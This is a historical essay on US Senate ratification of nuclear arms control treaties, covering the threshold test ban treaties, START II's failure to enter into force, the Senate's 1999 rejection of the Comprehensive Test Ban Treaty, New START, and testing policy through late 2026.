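Senators now worried less about Soviet cheating than about Soviet inspectors in Nevada. The Intelligence Committee wanted the President to certify, before exchanging the instruments of ratification, that the government had enough time and money to protect its secrets. It also wanted the Senate's consent for any change to an essential verification rule. The committee's chairman, Boren, told the Senate in *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance* (1990) that a written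 assurance from Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had persuaded him personally that the certification was unnecessary. Boren feared that a delay might make the United States miss the chance to monitor a Soviet test.

On 25 September the Senate agreed to the resolution of ratification by 98 votes to 0, as Voteview's *Vote 562* (1990) records. This last review took 89 days from the Senate's receipt of the protocols, compared with 123 days for the INF Treaty. The two governments exchanged the instruments of ratification on 11 December, and both treaties entered into force that day.

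### Who was responsible for the sixteen years

| Period | Approximate length | Cause of the delay | Who was mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 to July 1976 | 2 years | Negotiating the treaty on peaceful explosions | Both governments |
| July 1976 to January 1981 | 4½ years | No Senate vote while Carter pursued a full ban | Carter and the Senate |
| January 1981 to 1987 | 6 to 7 years | Reagan's demand for better verification | Reagan, with some Soviet responsibility |
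| 1987 to June 1990 | 3 years | Negotiating the new protocols | Both governments |
| June to December 1990 | 6 months | Senate review and ratification | The Senate, then both governments |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence attributed the lack of consent to successive administrations, which had judged seismic monitoring from abroad inadequate. This explanation fits Reagan's presidency better than Carter's, because in 1977 Carter's officials told the Senate they could verify the treaties adequately and asked it to act promptly. The Senate therefore shares responsibility for the delay after those hearings and for not holding a floor vote on the treaties in 1987, although by then Reagan wanted new verification rules before the treaties took effect.

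Moscow's share of the responsibility is harder to measure. Moscow contributed to the first delay by insisting on its programme of peaceful nuclear explosions, but in 1976 it accepted observers for some of them, and in 1977 it pressed for the treaties to enter into force early. Ifft credits Gorbachev's openness for the much more intrusive verification rules of 1990. Gorbachev did not come to power until 1985, so Reagan might not have obtained those rules sooner even if he had made them a priority from the start.

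### Whether the delay was worth it

The delay produced a treaty that was easier to verify. The United States could now take its own measurements at Soviet test sites, whereas under the 1974 text it would have depended on Soviet data and distant instruments. The unanimous vote suggests that the new protocols removed the Senate's main objection.

But the benefit was smaller than that suggests. Some of the improvement in yield estimates came from research that did not need a new protocol, and the original data exchange would have helped sooner. The two countries also hardly used the new rules. Soviet inspectors monitored two US tests before American testing stopped in 1992. The United States never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty, because Gorbachev suspended testing in 1991.

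The argument that the delay prevented a full test ban rests partly on Warnke's warning about American reliability. The treaty committed both countries to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground weapons tests (FAS, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1974). In 1990, Glenn called the two treaties the only tangible results of efforts towards a full ban since 1963, in additional views attached to the Intelligence Committee's report.

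Talks on a full test ban began in 1977 even though the two earlier treaties were unratified, and Reagan ended the talks. The delay in ratification mattered more after 1986, when he made better verification of those treaties a precondition for negotiating further limits. Negotiations on a full ban resumed only in 1994, under President Clinton, and the Senate rejected the resulting treaty in 1999. If the United States had ratified the two earlier treaties in 1977, Reagan would have had one less reason to postpone a full ban, but he could still have refused to negotiate one.

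## START II, approved by the Senate and never in force

Both the US and Russian legislatures approved START II, but it never entered into force. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed this second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in Moscow on 3 January 1993. It would have cut each country's deployed long-range nuclear warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500, and banned land-based long-range missiles carrying more than one warhead.

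| Stage | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Submission to the legislature | 15 January 1993, 12 days after signature | 22 June 1995, 900 days after signature |
| Approval | 26 January 1996, 1,106 days after submission | 14 April 2000 (lower house), 1,758 days after submission |

These dates follow the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) puts the treaty's submission to the Senate five days later, on 20 January. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START II* wrongly dates the Senate's approval to September 1996; the roll call in the Congressional Record (1996) is from 26 January.

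### What the treaty required

START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads but counted bombers as carrying far fewer weapons than they could. START II set lower limits and counted the weapons that each type of bomber was actually equipped to carry. It required each country to cut to 4,250 warheads within seven years of START I's entry into force, and to 3,500 by 1 January 2003, with no more than 1,750 of those on submarines.

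The ban on multiple-warhead land missiles was meant to make a first strike less attractive. An attacker who hits one silo can destroy all ten warheads on the missile inside, so the missile's owner has a reason to fire it early in a crisis. Submarines at sea are harder to find, and the treaty let their missiles keep several warheads.

This suited the United States, which had most of its warheads on submarines, while multiple-warhead land missiles were the core of the Russian force. The rules on removing warheads also favoured the United States. In general, a country could take no more than four warheads off a missile. Most American multiple-warhead land missiles carried three, so the United States could reduce them to one and keep them. Most of the Russian ones carried ten, so Russia would have had to eliminate them. In the last weeks of negotiation, the United States conceded that Russia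 could keep 105 six-warhead missiles by removing five warheads from each, and could reuse 90 silos for single-warhead missiles.

### Why the Senate took three years

START II could not enter into force until START I did, on 5 December 1994. Russia had refused to complete START I until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and Ukraine was the last to join. The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on START II in May and June 1993, and then waited. The first 689 days of the Senate stage therefore did not delay the treaty.

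The Senate itself caused the remaining 417 days of delay, mostly for reasons unrelated to the treaty's contents. The committee resumed hearings in January 1995 and finished them in March. Woolf (2006), in *Nuclear Arms Control*, attributes the pause that followed to a dispute over reorganising the State Department and abolishing the separate US arms control agency. After Senate leaders settled that dispute, the committee approved the treaty 18 to 0 on 12 December.

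A second dispute then delayed the treaty on the Senate floor. Strom Thurmond, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, refused on 22 December to let the Senate set a time limit for debate until the Clinton administration supported that year's defence bill. The bill required a national missile defence by 2003, which the administration said would breach the 1972 ABM Treaty and give Russia a reason to reject START II. Thurmond denied both claims. He did not oppose START II, and told the Senate that "there is no threat to it here", according to the Congressional Record (1995).

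President Clinton vetoed the bill, and Congress revised it. The Congressional Record (1996) shows that the Senate passed the new version by 56 votes to 34 on 26 January and turned to START II immediately afterwards. It approved the treaty that day by 87 votes to 4. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, voted against it, although his committee had recommended it unanimously.

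One of the Senate's conditions, which became important later, stated that ratifying START II did not oblige the United States to accept any change to the ABM Treaty. The committee wrote it because Russian officials were implying that their approval of START II depended on American compliance with the ABM Treaty as Russia read it.

The full Senate also added a declaration that was not in the committee's draft. In the U.S. Senate's *START II Treaty* (1996), senators declared that any agreement materially changing the treaty's obligations, "including the time frame for implementation", should come back to them for consent. START II already required amendments to be ratified, so a new deadline would have needed the Senate's consent anyway.

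### Why the Duma took longer

Yeltsin waited almost two and a half years before sending the treaty to the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. Many deputies thought it a bad bargain. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, estimated that Russia would need to spend $40 billion to $50 billion on 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach the number of warheads the treaty allowed. Others pointed out that the United States could store the warheads it removed and put them back if the treaty collapsed.

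Supporters of the treaty accepted much of this criticism. They argued that Russia's force would shrink with or without a treaty because its old missiles were wearing out, and that only START II would make the United States shrink its force too. They hoped that a third treaty, START III, would then lower the limits to a level Russia could afford. Opponents feared that the United States would take the benefits of START II and never agree to START III. The Clinton administration gave them some reason to fear this by refusing to open formal negotiations on START III until START II was settled.

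Deputies also wanted to know how their government would pay for the remaining nuclear forces, and they objected to NATO's plans to admit countries in central and eastern Europe. According to *Arms Control after START II* (Woolf and Goldman, 2001), the American government's repeated urging to approve START II convinced many deputies that they could use the treaty as leverage in other disputes.

Russian domestic politics caused some of the delay. In April 1998 Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by refusing to take up his other priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* records that fewer than 50 deputies came to a briefing on the treaty that June, although the organisers had expected more than 150. The Duma postponed a vote planned for December 1998 after American and British air strikes on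 Iraq, and cancelled another, set for 2 April 1999, after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

The deadlock ended when Russia's leadership changed. Parties allied with Vladimir Putin won control of the Duma in December 1999, and Yeltsin resigned on New Year's Eve. Putin won the presidential election in March 2000 and pressed for approval of the treaty. The Duma approved it by 288 to 131 on 14 April, and the upper house by 122 to 15 five days later. *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000) dates Russia's ratification to 4 May, when Putin signed the resolution.

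### The agreements of 1997

While the Duma delayed, the treaty's timetable became impractical. If START II had entered into force in 1993, as both countries expected, they would have had almost ten years to make the cuts. By early 1997, fewer than six years remained. Russia lacked the money to destroy so many missiles that quickly, and many of them would reach the end of their service lives a few years later anyway.

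Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997 and agreed to move the final deadline by five years, to 31 December 2007. They also agreed that START III should limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads. On 26 September, their foreign ministers met in New York and signed a protocol setting the new deadline. To prevent Russia from keeping the missiles ready for use during the extra years, the ministers exchanged letters promising that both sides would deactivate the missiles by the end of 2003, for example by removing their warheads.

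The two governments also signed agreements with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan that day to settle questions about the ABM Treaty. One was a memorandum naming Russia and those three countries as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. The others distinguished defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty limited, from defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not. The United States wanted this distinction because it was developing advanced defences against shorter-range missiles, and Russia wanted assurance that the United States could not use them against Russian long-range missiles.

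Yeltsin submitted the protocol to the Duma in April 1998, so the Russian parliament approved the treaty in 2000 with the new deadline, whereas the Senate had approved it with the old one. As Woolf and Goldman put it, the two countries had approved "two different Treaties".

| Agreement | US Senate | Russian parliament |
|---|---|---|
| START II as signed in 1993 | Approved in January 1996 | Approved in April 2000, with the protocol |
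| Protocol extending the deadline | Never received it | Approved in April 2000 |
| Memorandum on successors under the ABM Treaty | Never received it | Approved in April 2000 |
| Statements separating the two kinds of missile defence | Never received them | Approved in April 2000 |

The protocol changed only the timetable, and Woolf and Goldman thought it unlikely to be controversial on its own. But under Article 9 of the Russian ratification law, Russia would not exchange the instruments of ratification until the United States had approved both the protocol and the ABM agreements. Article 2 treated US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for Russia to leave START II. Duma deputies wanted the United States to lose something valuable if it abandoned the ABM Treaty.

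The two legislatures had therefore approved START II on incompatible terms. The Senate had denied any link between START II and changes to the ABM Treaty, whereas the Duma had made that link a condition of entry into force.

### Why Clinton did not submit the package

The Clinton administration had decided in 1997 to hold all the agreements until the Duma approved START II, then send them to the Senate together. It hoped senators who disliked the ABM agreements would accept them to bring START II into force. Woolf and Goldman judged that this might have worked in 1997 or 1998. But by the time the Duma voted, intelligence estimates of a missile threat from North Korea, Iran and Iraq had strengthened the Senate's support for missile defence. Senators who objected to the ABM Treaty's limits might have been willing to lose START II.

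Defeat could also have endangered the ABM Treaty. Some senators argued that it had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved, and that only the Senate's consent to the memorandum on successors could revive it. If Clinton had submitted the agreements and the Senate had rejected the memorandum, those senators could have said that the United States was free to build any missile defence it liked.

He also could not easily have submitted the protocol without the ABM agreements. If the Senate had approved only the protocol, Russia would still have had to amend its ratification law before START II could enter into force. Some senators might also have voted against the protocol to protest being denied a vote on the ABM agreements.

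Helms made the prospects worse on 26 April 2000, 12 days after the Duma's vote, when he said that any amended ABM Treaty negotiated by the Clinton administration would be "dead on arrival" at his committee. He was referring to a separate plan to let the United States build a limited missile defence in Alaska, but he had also indicated that the 1997 ABM agreements would fail. Two days before the Duma voted, *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 2000) had called the Senate's rejection of the 1997 agreements "all but certain".

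The evidence supports Clinton's expectation but does not prove it. More than 20 senators publicly promised to block any deal that allowed only a limited missile defence, but defeating a treaty normally takes 34, and they were objecting to a different agreement. Clinton left office in January 2001 without submitting the 1997 package to the Senate.

### The end in June 2002

President George W. Bush did not submit the 1997 agreements either. His administration considered the ABM Treaty out of date and wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. On 13 December 2001 Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by its signature of START II, which ended its duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

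By then the two governments had a substitute for START II's warhead limit. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, signed on 24 May 2002, required each to reduce its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The Senate consented to it in March 2003. The Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* notes that the new treaty did not restrict multiple-warhead land missiles. The United States therefore lost the ban on those missiles, the part of START II it had valued most.

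### Whether the Senate or the Duma blocked it

The Senate approved the original START II treaty overwhelmingly and never received the amended one, so it never rejected START II. Its delay in 1995 did little harm, because the Duma was not ready to vote until years after the Senate had finished. But expected opposition in the Senate discouraged Clinton from submitting the 1997 package. A minority of senators can therefore block an agreement without voting on it if the President believes they have enough votes to defeat it.

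The usual criticism of the Duma explains START II's delay better than its failure to enter into force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the treaty's end to Russia's withdrawal from it after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and describes the Duma's earlier delays as a protest against NATO expansion and American military action. Those delays made the new deadline necessary, and Article 9 tied that deadline to agreements that many senators disliked. Even so, the Duma approved START II, and in April 2000 the United States had to act next.

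Presidents Clinton and Bush both declined to take that step, Clinton because he feared defeat and Bush because he wanted to be free of the ABM Treaty, which the package would have preserved. The Duma did the most to delay START II, but decisions in Washington kept it from entering into force after both legislatures had voted.

Russia's long delay was so damaging because it reopened a question the Senate had already settled. The treaty's final deadline was a calendar date, so each year of waiting left less time for the cuts. When the two governments changed the date, the Senate's consent no longer covered the whole agreement. They then needed another two-thirds vote from a Senate whose priorities had shifted, and the Duma had time to attach new demands. The negotiators could have reduced this risk by counting the final deadline from START II's own entry into force. Russia would then have had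 its full ten years however late the Duma voted, and the protocol changing the date might have been unnecessary.

A better deadline would not have resolved the dispute over missile defence. If START II had entered into force in 1998, Russia could still have left it when the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. Putin had threatened to leave the whole system of arms treaties if that happened, but he did not fully carry out the threat. Both countries were still observing START I in 2006, according to Woolf. START II would have been harder for Russia to keep, because it banned the land missiles that offered a relatively cheap way to overwhelm an American defence.

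## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, voted down in 1999

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. It bans nuclear explosions of any size, including peaceful ones, and has no end date. The 1974 treaty had only limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the new treaty, 48 in favour and 51 against. It was the first security treaty the Senate had voted down since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

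| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Signature to submission | 24 September 1996 to 23 September 1997 | 364 |
| Submission to agreement on a vote | 23 September 1997 to 1 October 1999 | 738 |
| Agreement on a vote to defeat | 1 to 13 October 1999 | 12 |

### Two years without a hearing

In January 1998 Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told Clinton that he would hold no hearings on the treaty until the administration submitted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty. Clinton was holding back the ABM agreements until the Duma approved START II, so the deadlock in Moscow also held up the test ban.

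Clinton did little to press the Senate to act on the treaty. Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition of groups campaigning for it, describes the delay in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. By early 1998 the administration had endorsements from four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories and the members of NATO. But it put nobody in charge of winning senators' votes. Officials concentrated on NATO expansion. Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo then dominated the first half of 1999.

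Senate Democrats, led on this issue by Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, began their own campaign that summer. On 20 July all 45 of them signed a letter asking for hearings and a vote. Helms replied by suggesting that Dorgan ask Clinton for the Kyoto and ABM agreements. On 8 September Dorgan threatened to obstruct the Senate's other business until the treaty reached the floor. The Democrats believed public opinion was on their side. Thomas Graham, a former ambassador, put support for ratification at 82 per cent in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, a press conference the day after the vote.

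### A vote at twelve days' notice

Meanwhile, Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, was quietly collecting votes against the treaty. He later said he had the 34 he needed by 14 September, and by the end of the month his group had 42. The Democrats did not know this. On 22 September their leaders met Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, and agreed to propose a non-binding resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. They discussed whether Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, might call a vote at short notice instead, but thought it unlikely.

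A week later Lott offered ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. The Democrats negotiated for more time and accepted his final offer on 1 October. Under its terms, the Senate would bypass the Foreign Relations Committee, debate the treaty for 18 hours and vote as early as 12 October. Each party's leaders could propose only one amendment to the resolution of ratification.

This last restriction mattered because conditions can win over doubtful senators. The Clinton administration had negotiated almost two dozen conditions to get the Chemical Weapons Convention through a Republican Senate in 1997. White House staff thought two weeks was too short to do this again and advised the Democratic leaders to refuse Lott's offer. The leaders feared that refusing would delay the treaty until at least mid-2001, and thought inaction could be as harmful as defeat. They had also spent the summer demanding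 a vote.

The Foreign Relations Committee held one day of hearings on the test ban. The White House complained that the committee had held 23 days of hearings on the INF Treaty and 19 on START I. The Armed Services Committee also questioned military leaders and weapons scientists about the test ban. Clinton began lobbying seriously only after the two parties had set a date for the vote.

### Detecting small tests

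The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit had been about the size of explosions that instruments had clearly recorded. A total ban was harder to verify, because a very small test might go undetected or look like an earthquake or a chemical explosion. Critics charged that the CIA could not tell whether Russia was secretly conducting small tests at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site.

Clinton agreed that such tests were difficult to detect but argued that the treaty would help detect them. It provided for 321 monitoring stations around the world and let members request inspections of suspicious sites. His military witnesses added that any test too small to detect would not be militarily significant.

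Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, disagreed. He told the Armed Services Committee that tests below one kiloton could be useful for certain weapon designs, and that monitoring was very unlikely to identify them. He also feared that the United States would obey a strict ban while other countries tested up to the limit of detection. Kimball replied that a test with an explosive yield of less than a few hundred tons could not show whether a thermonuclear weapon worked. These weapons use a fission explosion to set off a much larger fusion explosion.

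Robinson and Kimball could both be right. A country might use small secret tests to refine a simple or low-yield weapon without learning enough to build a new thermonuclear one. Kimball thought verification was adequate if a country that cheated would risk more than it could gain, but no monitoring system of the time was good enough for senators who wanted every violation detected.

### Keeping the weapons reliable

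The United States had not conducted a nuclear test since 1992. It was spending $4.5 billion a year on "stockpile stewardship", a programme to maintain its weapons through inspections, computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told senators that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without tests, and that the programme would not be fully operational for another ten years.

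The directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, testified on 7 October. They said the country was entering "uncharted waters" and could not be sure the programme would succeed. When Senator Carl Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if the government fully funded the programme and the Senate adopted six safeguards Clinton had set out in 1995. In a joint statement the next day, they said they were confident that a fully supported programme could maintain the nuclear deterrent without testing.

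The directors had given the treaty conditional support. Opponents quoted their doubts, and supporters quoted their endorsement. One of the six safeguards addressed the directors' main worry. The President would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a weapon type they considered critical. The other safeguards were commitments to preserve the laboratories and the ability to test, and to improve monitoring and intelligence.

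Both sides also cited the record of past tests. Lott and Kyl relied on a 1987 Lawrence Livermore report, which found that one-third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems. Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, cited a 1996 study by the three laboratories, which found that nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 830 defects discovered between 1958 and 1993.

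The two figures measure different things. The first counts weapon designs and includes tests that checked whether a repair had worked. The second counts individual defects by how scientists found them, which was mostly by taking warheads apart. Tests were therefore a poor way to find faults, but they were sometimes useful for confirming a repair.

Richard Garwin, a weapons physicist, told the Foreign Relations Committee that such confirmation was unnecessary if the laboratories rebuilt worn parts to the original specifications, because earlier tests had proved those designs. His argument held only if the laboratories could reproduce the parts faithfully for decades. Kimball acknowledged that changes in design or manufacture could reduce confidence in the weapons.

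### A ban without an end date

Schlesinger particularly disliked the treaty's unlimited duration. A permanent ban required senators to have much more confidence in the stewardship programme, which scientists were still building, than a ten-year ban would have. American negotiators had earlier sought an option to leave after ten years and permission for limited testing, but dropped both because other governments strongly opposed them.

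Supporters replied that any member could withdraw from the treaty if its "supreme national interests" required it. A President could therefore resume testing legally, but would have to tell the world that the United States no longer trusted one of its most important weapons. After the vote, some commentators proposed adding a time limit and allowing small tests. Kimball thought this unrealistic because 61 states had negotiated the text and 155 had signed it.

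### Why the postponement failed

By 5 October Senate leaders of both parties could see that the treaty lacked the votes, and they began discussing how to avoid a public defeat. Lott would agree to a delay if Clinton requested it and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton requested the delay in writing on 11 October but refused to make the promise. The next day, 24 Republicans and 38 Democrats signed a letter supporting postponement.

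Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, then gave his own assurance that he would not seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", by which he meant new nuclear tests in South Asia. Lott tentatively agreed.

But the Senate had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent and needed unanimous consent to change the schedule. The same rule that allows one senator to slow a treaty down therefore let five senators force a vote that 62 did not want. The five were Helms, Kyl, James Inhofe, Paul Coverdell and Bob Smith. Smith said in a floor speech that a delay would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty.

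The Democrats' one remaining option was to defeat the motion to return to the Executive Calendar, which the Senate had to pass by a simple majority to reach the treaty. Lott made the motion and treated it as a test of party loyalty. It passed by 55 to 45, with every Republican in favour. Five of the 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay could have blocked it by voting with the Democrats.

Only four Republicans voted for the treaty: John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter. Robert Byrd, a Democrat, answered "present". The presiding officer ruled that the treaty had failed to win two-thirds of the senators present, according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). With Byrd counted as present, it needed 67 votes and fell 19 short. The Senate immediately tabled a motion to reconsider, so supporters could not seek a quick reversal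 like the one that saved the British tax convention in 1978.

### Why the treaty lost

Lott said the Senate had rejected the treaty because it was flawed and impossible to verify. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* made the same case by listing Republicans who voted no but were not isolationists, among them Richard Lugar, Olympia Snowe and Pete Domenici. Lugar, the best example, had consistently supported arms control and thought the debate absurdly short, but he still objected to the treaty itself. However, he also said that many senators knew little about it, so it is doubtful that all 51 opponents had weighed its merits.

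Clinton blamed partisanship, and complained that many Republicans had decided to vote no before hearing any witnesses. Kyl's count in September supports Clinton on the timing, but it doesn't show that those senators were being partisan, because Kyl's group had spent months briefing senators on the treaty's alleged defects. The vote to return to the Executive Calendar is better evidence of partisanship, because four Republicans who wanted the treaty, and many more who wanted a delay, joined their leader in moving to a vote that would defeat it.

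*Arms Control to Suit a New World*, a November 1999 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, offered another explanation, that the end of the Cold War had transformed strategic conditions and, with them, arms control. But many of the same senators had helped approve START II in 1996, more than four years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Changed strategic conditions therefore cannot explain the defeat without some objection specific to the test ban.

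Kimball wanted the treaty approved and the Ashbrook Center thought it deserved to fail, but both faulted Clinton for making too little effort. In November 1999 the administration announced a task force to work with senators on their objections, which Kimball thought it should have done two years earlier. The Democrats also made a serious error by demanding a vote without knowing how many Republicans had already committed themselves.

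Objections to the treaty, reinforced by Kyl's early lobbying, best explain why it had so little Republican support. Party loyalty and the Democrats' miscalculation explain why the Senate voted on it in October 1999. A longer review might have changed some votes, as it had for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the 24 Republicans who wanted a delay did not promise to support the treaty later. Kimball himself concluded that nobody could know whether a better campaign would have succeeded.

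### The moratorium after the vote

Within hours of the defeat, Clinton said the United States would continue the testing moratorium it had observed since 1992. The treaty returned to the Foreign Relations Committee when that Congress ended.

The defeat also raised the legal question of whether the United States, as a signatory, still had a duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to foreign leaders on 18 October that the United States would continue to respect it. Lott and Helms argued that the Senate's vote had ended the duty. Kimball replied that, by long practice, the President decides when to abandon a signed treaty that the Senate has not approved.

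President George W. Bush came closer to abandoning the treaty. Nagan and Slemmens (2010) quote a 2007 letter in which his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, wrote that the administration did not support the treaty or intend to seek the Senate's consent. The administration nevertheless kept the moratorium on nuclear testing. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he lacked the votes and turned to the New START treaty instead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Trump's first administration declined to pursue ratification, and President Biden supported the treaty but did not press the Senate to reconsider it.

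The day after the vote, speakers at the Arms Control Association's press conference said that Russia, China, India or Pakistan might resume testing. None has openly done so. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. But the vote did ease the pressure on some governments to join the treaty. Cirincione (1999) quoted an Indian analyst as saying that India could "just relax now", and India has still not signed.

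### The missing ratifications

The Senate's consent alone could not have brought the treaty into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. These were the countries with nuclear research or power reactors in 1996, according to the NTI's *comprehensive test ban treaty* page. Russia and China were among those that had not yet ratified when the Senate voted.

By 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. The other nine of the 44 fall into three groups.

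| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel |
| Signed and ratified, then withdrew ratification | Russia |
| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The rule ensures that no important nuclear state can stay out while the treaty binds its rivals, but it also gives each of the 44 states a veto. Some have reasons for delay that the Senate cannot remove. In 2026 an Iranian diplomat said that American and Israeli attacks on his country's nuclear sites could further delay the treaty's entry into force, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*.

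The treaty's monitoring network has nevertheless been operating for years. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that more than 90 per cent of the planned 337 stations and laboratories were ready. Russia hosts 32 of them and still sends their data to Vienna. The organisation cannot inspect a suspicious site until the treaty is in force, but about 250 experts practised such an inspection in Namibia in 2026.

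### American and Russian policy in late 2026

In October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear, because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that some people expected nuclear explosions while others thought he meant missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied any plan for explosive tests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had not conducted one by 24 September 2026.

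The American government has also accused Russia and China of secret low-yield tests. It alleges that China conducted one in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. Kimball, now the director of the Arms Control Association, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the treaty's monitoring system and other seismic networks were inconclusive. The treaty's opponents in 1999 had predicted this kind of uncertainty. But the United States lacks the on-site inspections that might resolve it, partly because the Senate rejected the treaty.

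American scientists are trying to improve detection by other means. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to help it recognise small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the type of testing the United States suspects China of conducting.

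Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Its foreign ministry told the state outlet Sputnik, in *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), that this had restored the balance with the United States, which had never ratified. The ministry said Russia still accepted its obligations under the treaty and maintained its own testing moratorium, but would respond if the United States or another signatory tested. Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (15 November 2026) reported that a senior Russian envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, considered a resumption of nuclear testing possible.

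## New START, what consent cost in 2010 and what followed its expiry in 2026

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. START I had expired four months earlier, ending the inspections that let each country check the other's long-range nuclear forces. The new treaty restored inspections, at up to 18 a year, and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty entered into force 303 days after signature, compared with 176 days for the INF Treaty.

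| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Signature to submission | 8 April to 13 May 2010 | 35 |
| Submission to Senate vote | 13 May to 22 December 2010 | 223 |
| Senate vote to entry into force | 22 December 2010 to 5 February 2011 | 45 |

Officials briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee five times during the negotiations. The committee then held 12 hearings between April and July 2010, according to its *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). On 16 September it voted 14 to 4 to report the treaty. Three Republicans, Richard Lugar, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, joined the 11 Democrats.

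The full Senate took up the treaty on 14 December, 89 days later. It voted 66 to 32 the next day to open debate, with nine Republicans in favour, as ProPublica's *Senate Vote 277* records. It voted 67 to 28 for cloture on 21 December and 71 to 26 to consent to the treaty on 22 December. With 97 senators voting, consent required 65 votes. The treaty would have failed if seven of the 13 Republicans who supported it had voted no.

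### Money for the weapons complex

Among Republicans, the administration tried hardest to persuade Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999. He tied his position to the budget for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. In May 2010 the administration promised to increase that budget by $10 billion over ten years.

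A 2009 law required a ten-year spending plan, which Obama sent to Congress on the day he submitted the treaty. The plan provided about $80 billion for the weapons complex, with annual spending starting at $7 billion in 2011 and peaking at $9 billion in 2018. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee put the increase at $9.16 billion after inflation, or just over 14 per cent. By the time of the vote, the plan had grown to more than $85 billion. The administration had also committed well over $100 billion to modernising missiles and bombers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward*.

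These totals overstate what the treaty cost the administration, which would have had to maintain its weapons anyway. The extra money for the weapons complex, roughly $15 billion over ten years, is a better measure. The general in charge of US nuclear forces told the committee that the complex needed sustained investment, so the administration might have spent some of that money without a treaty.

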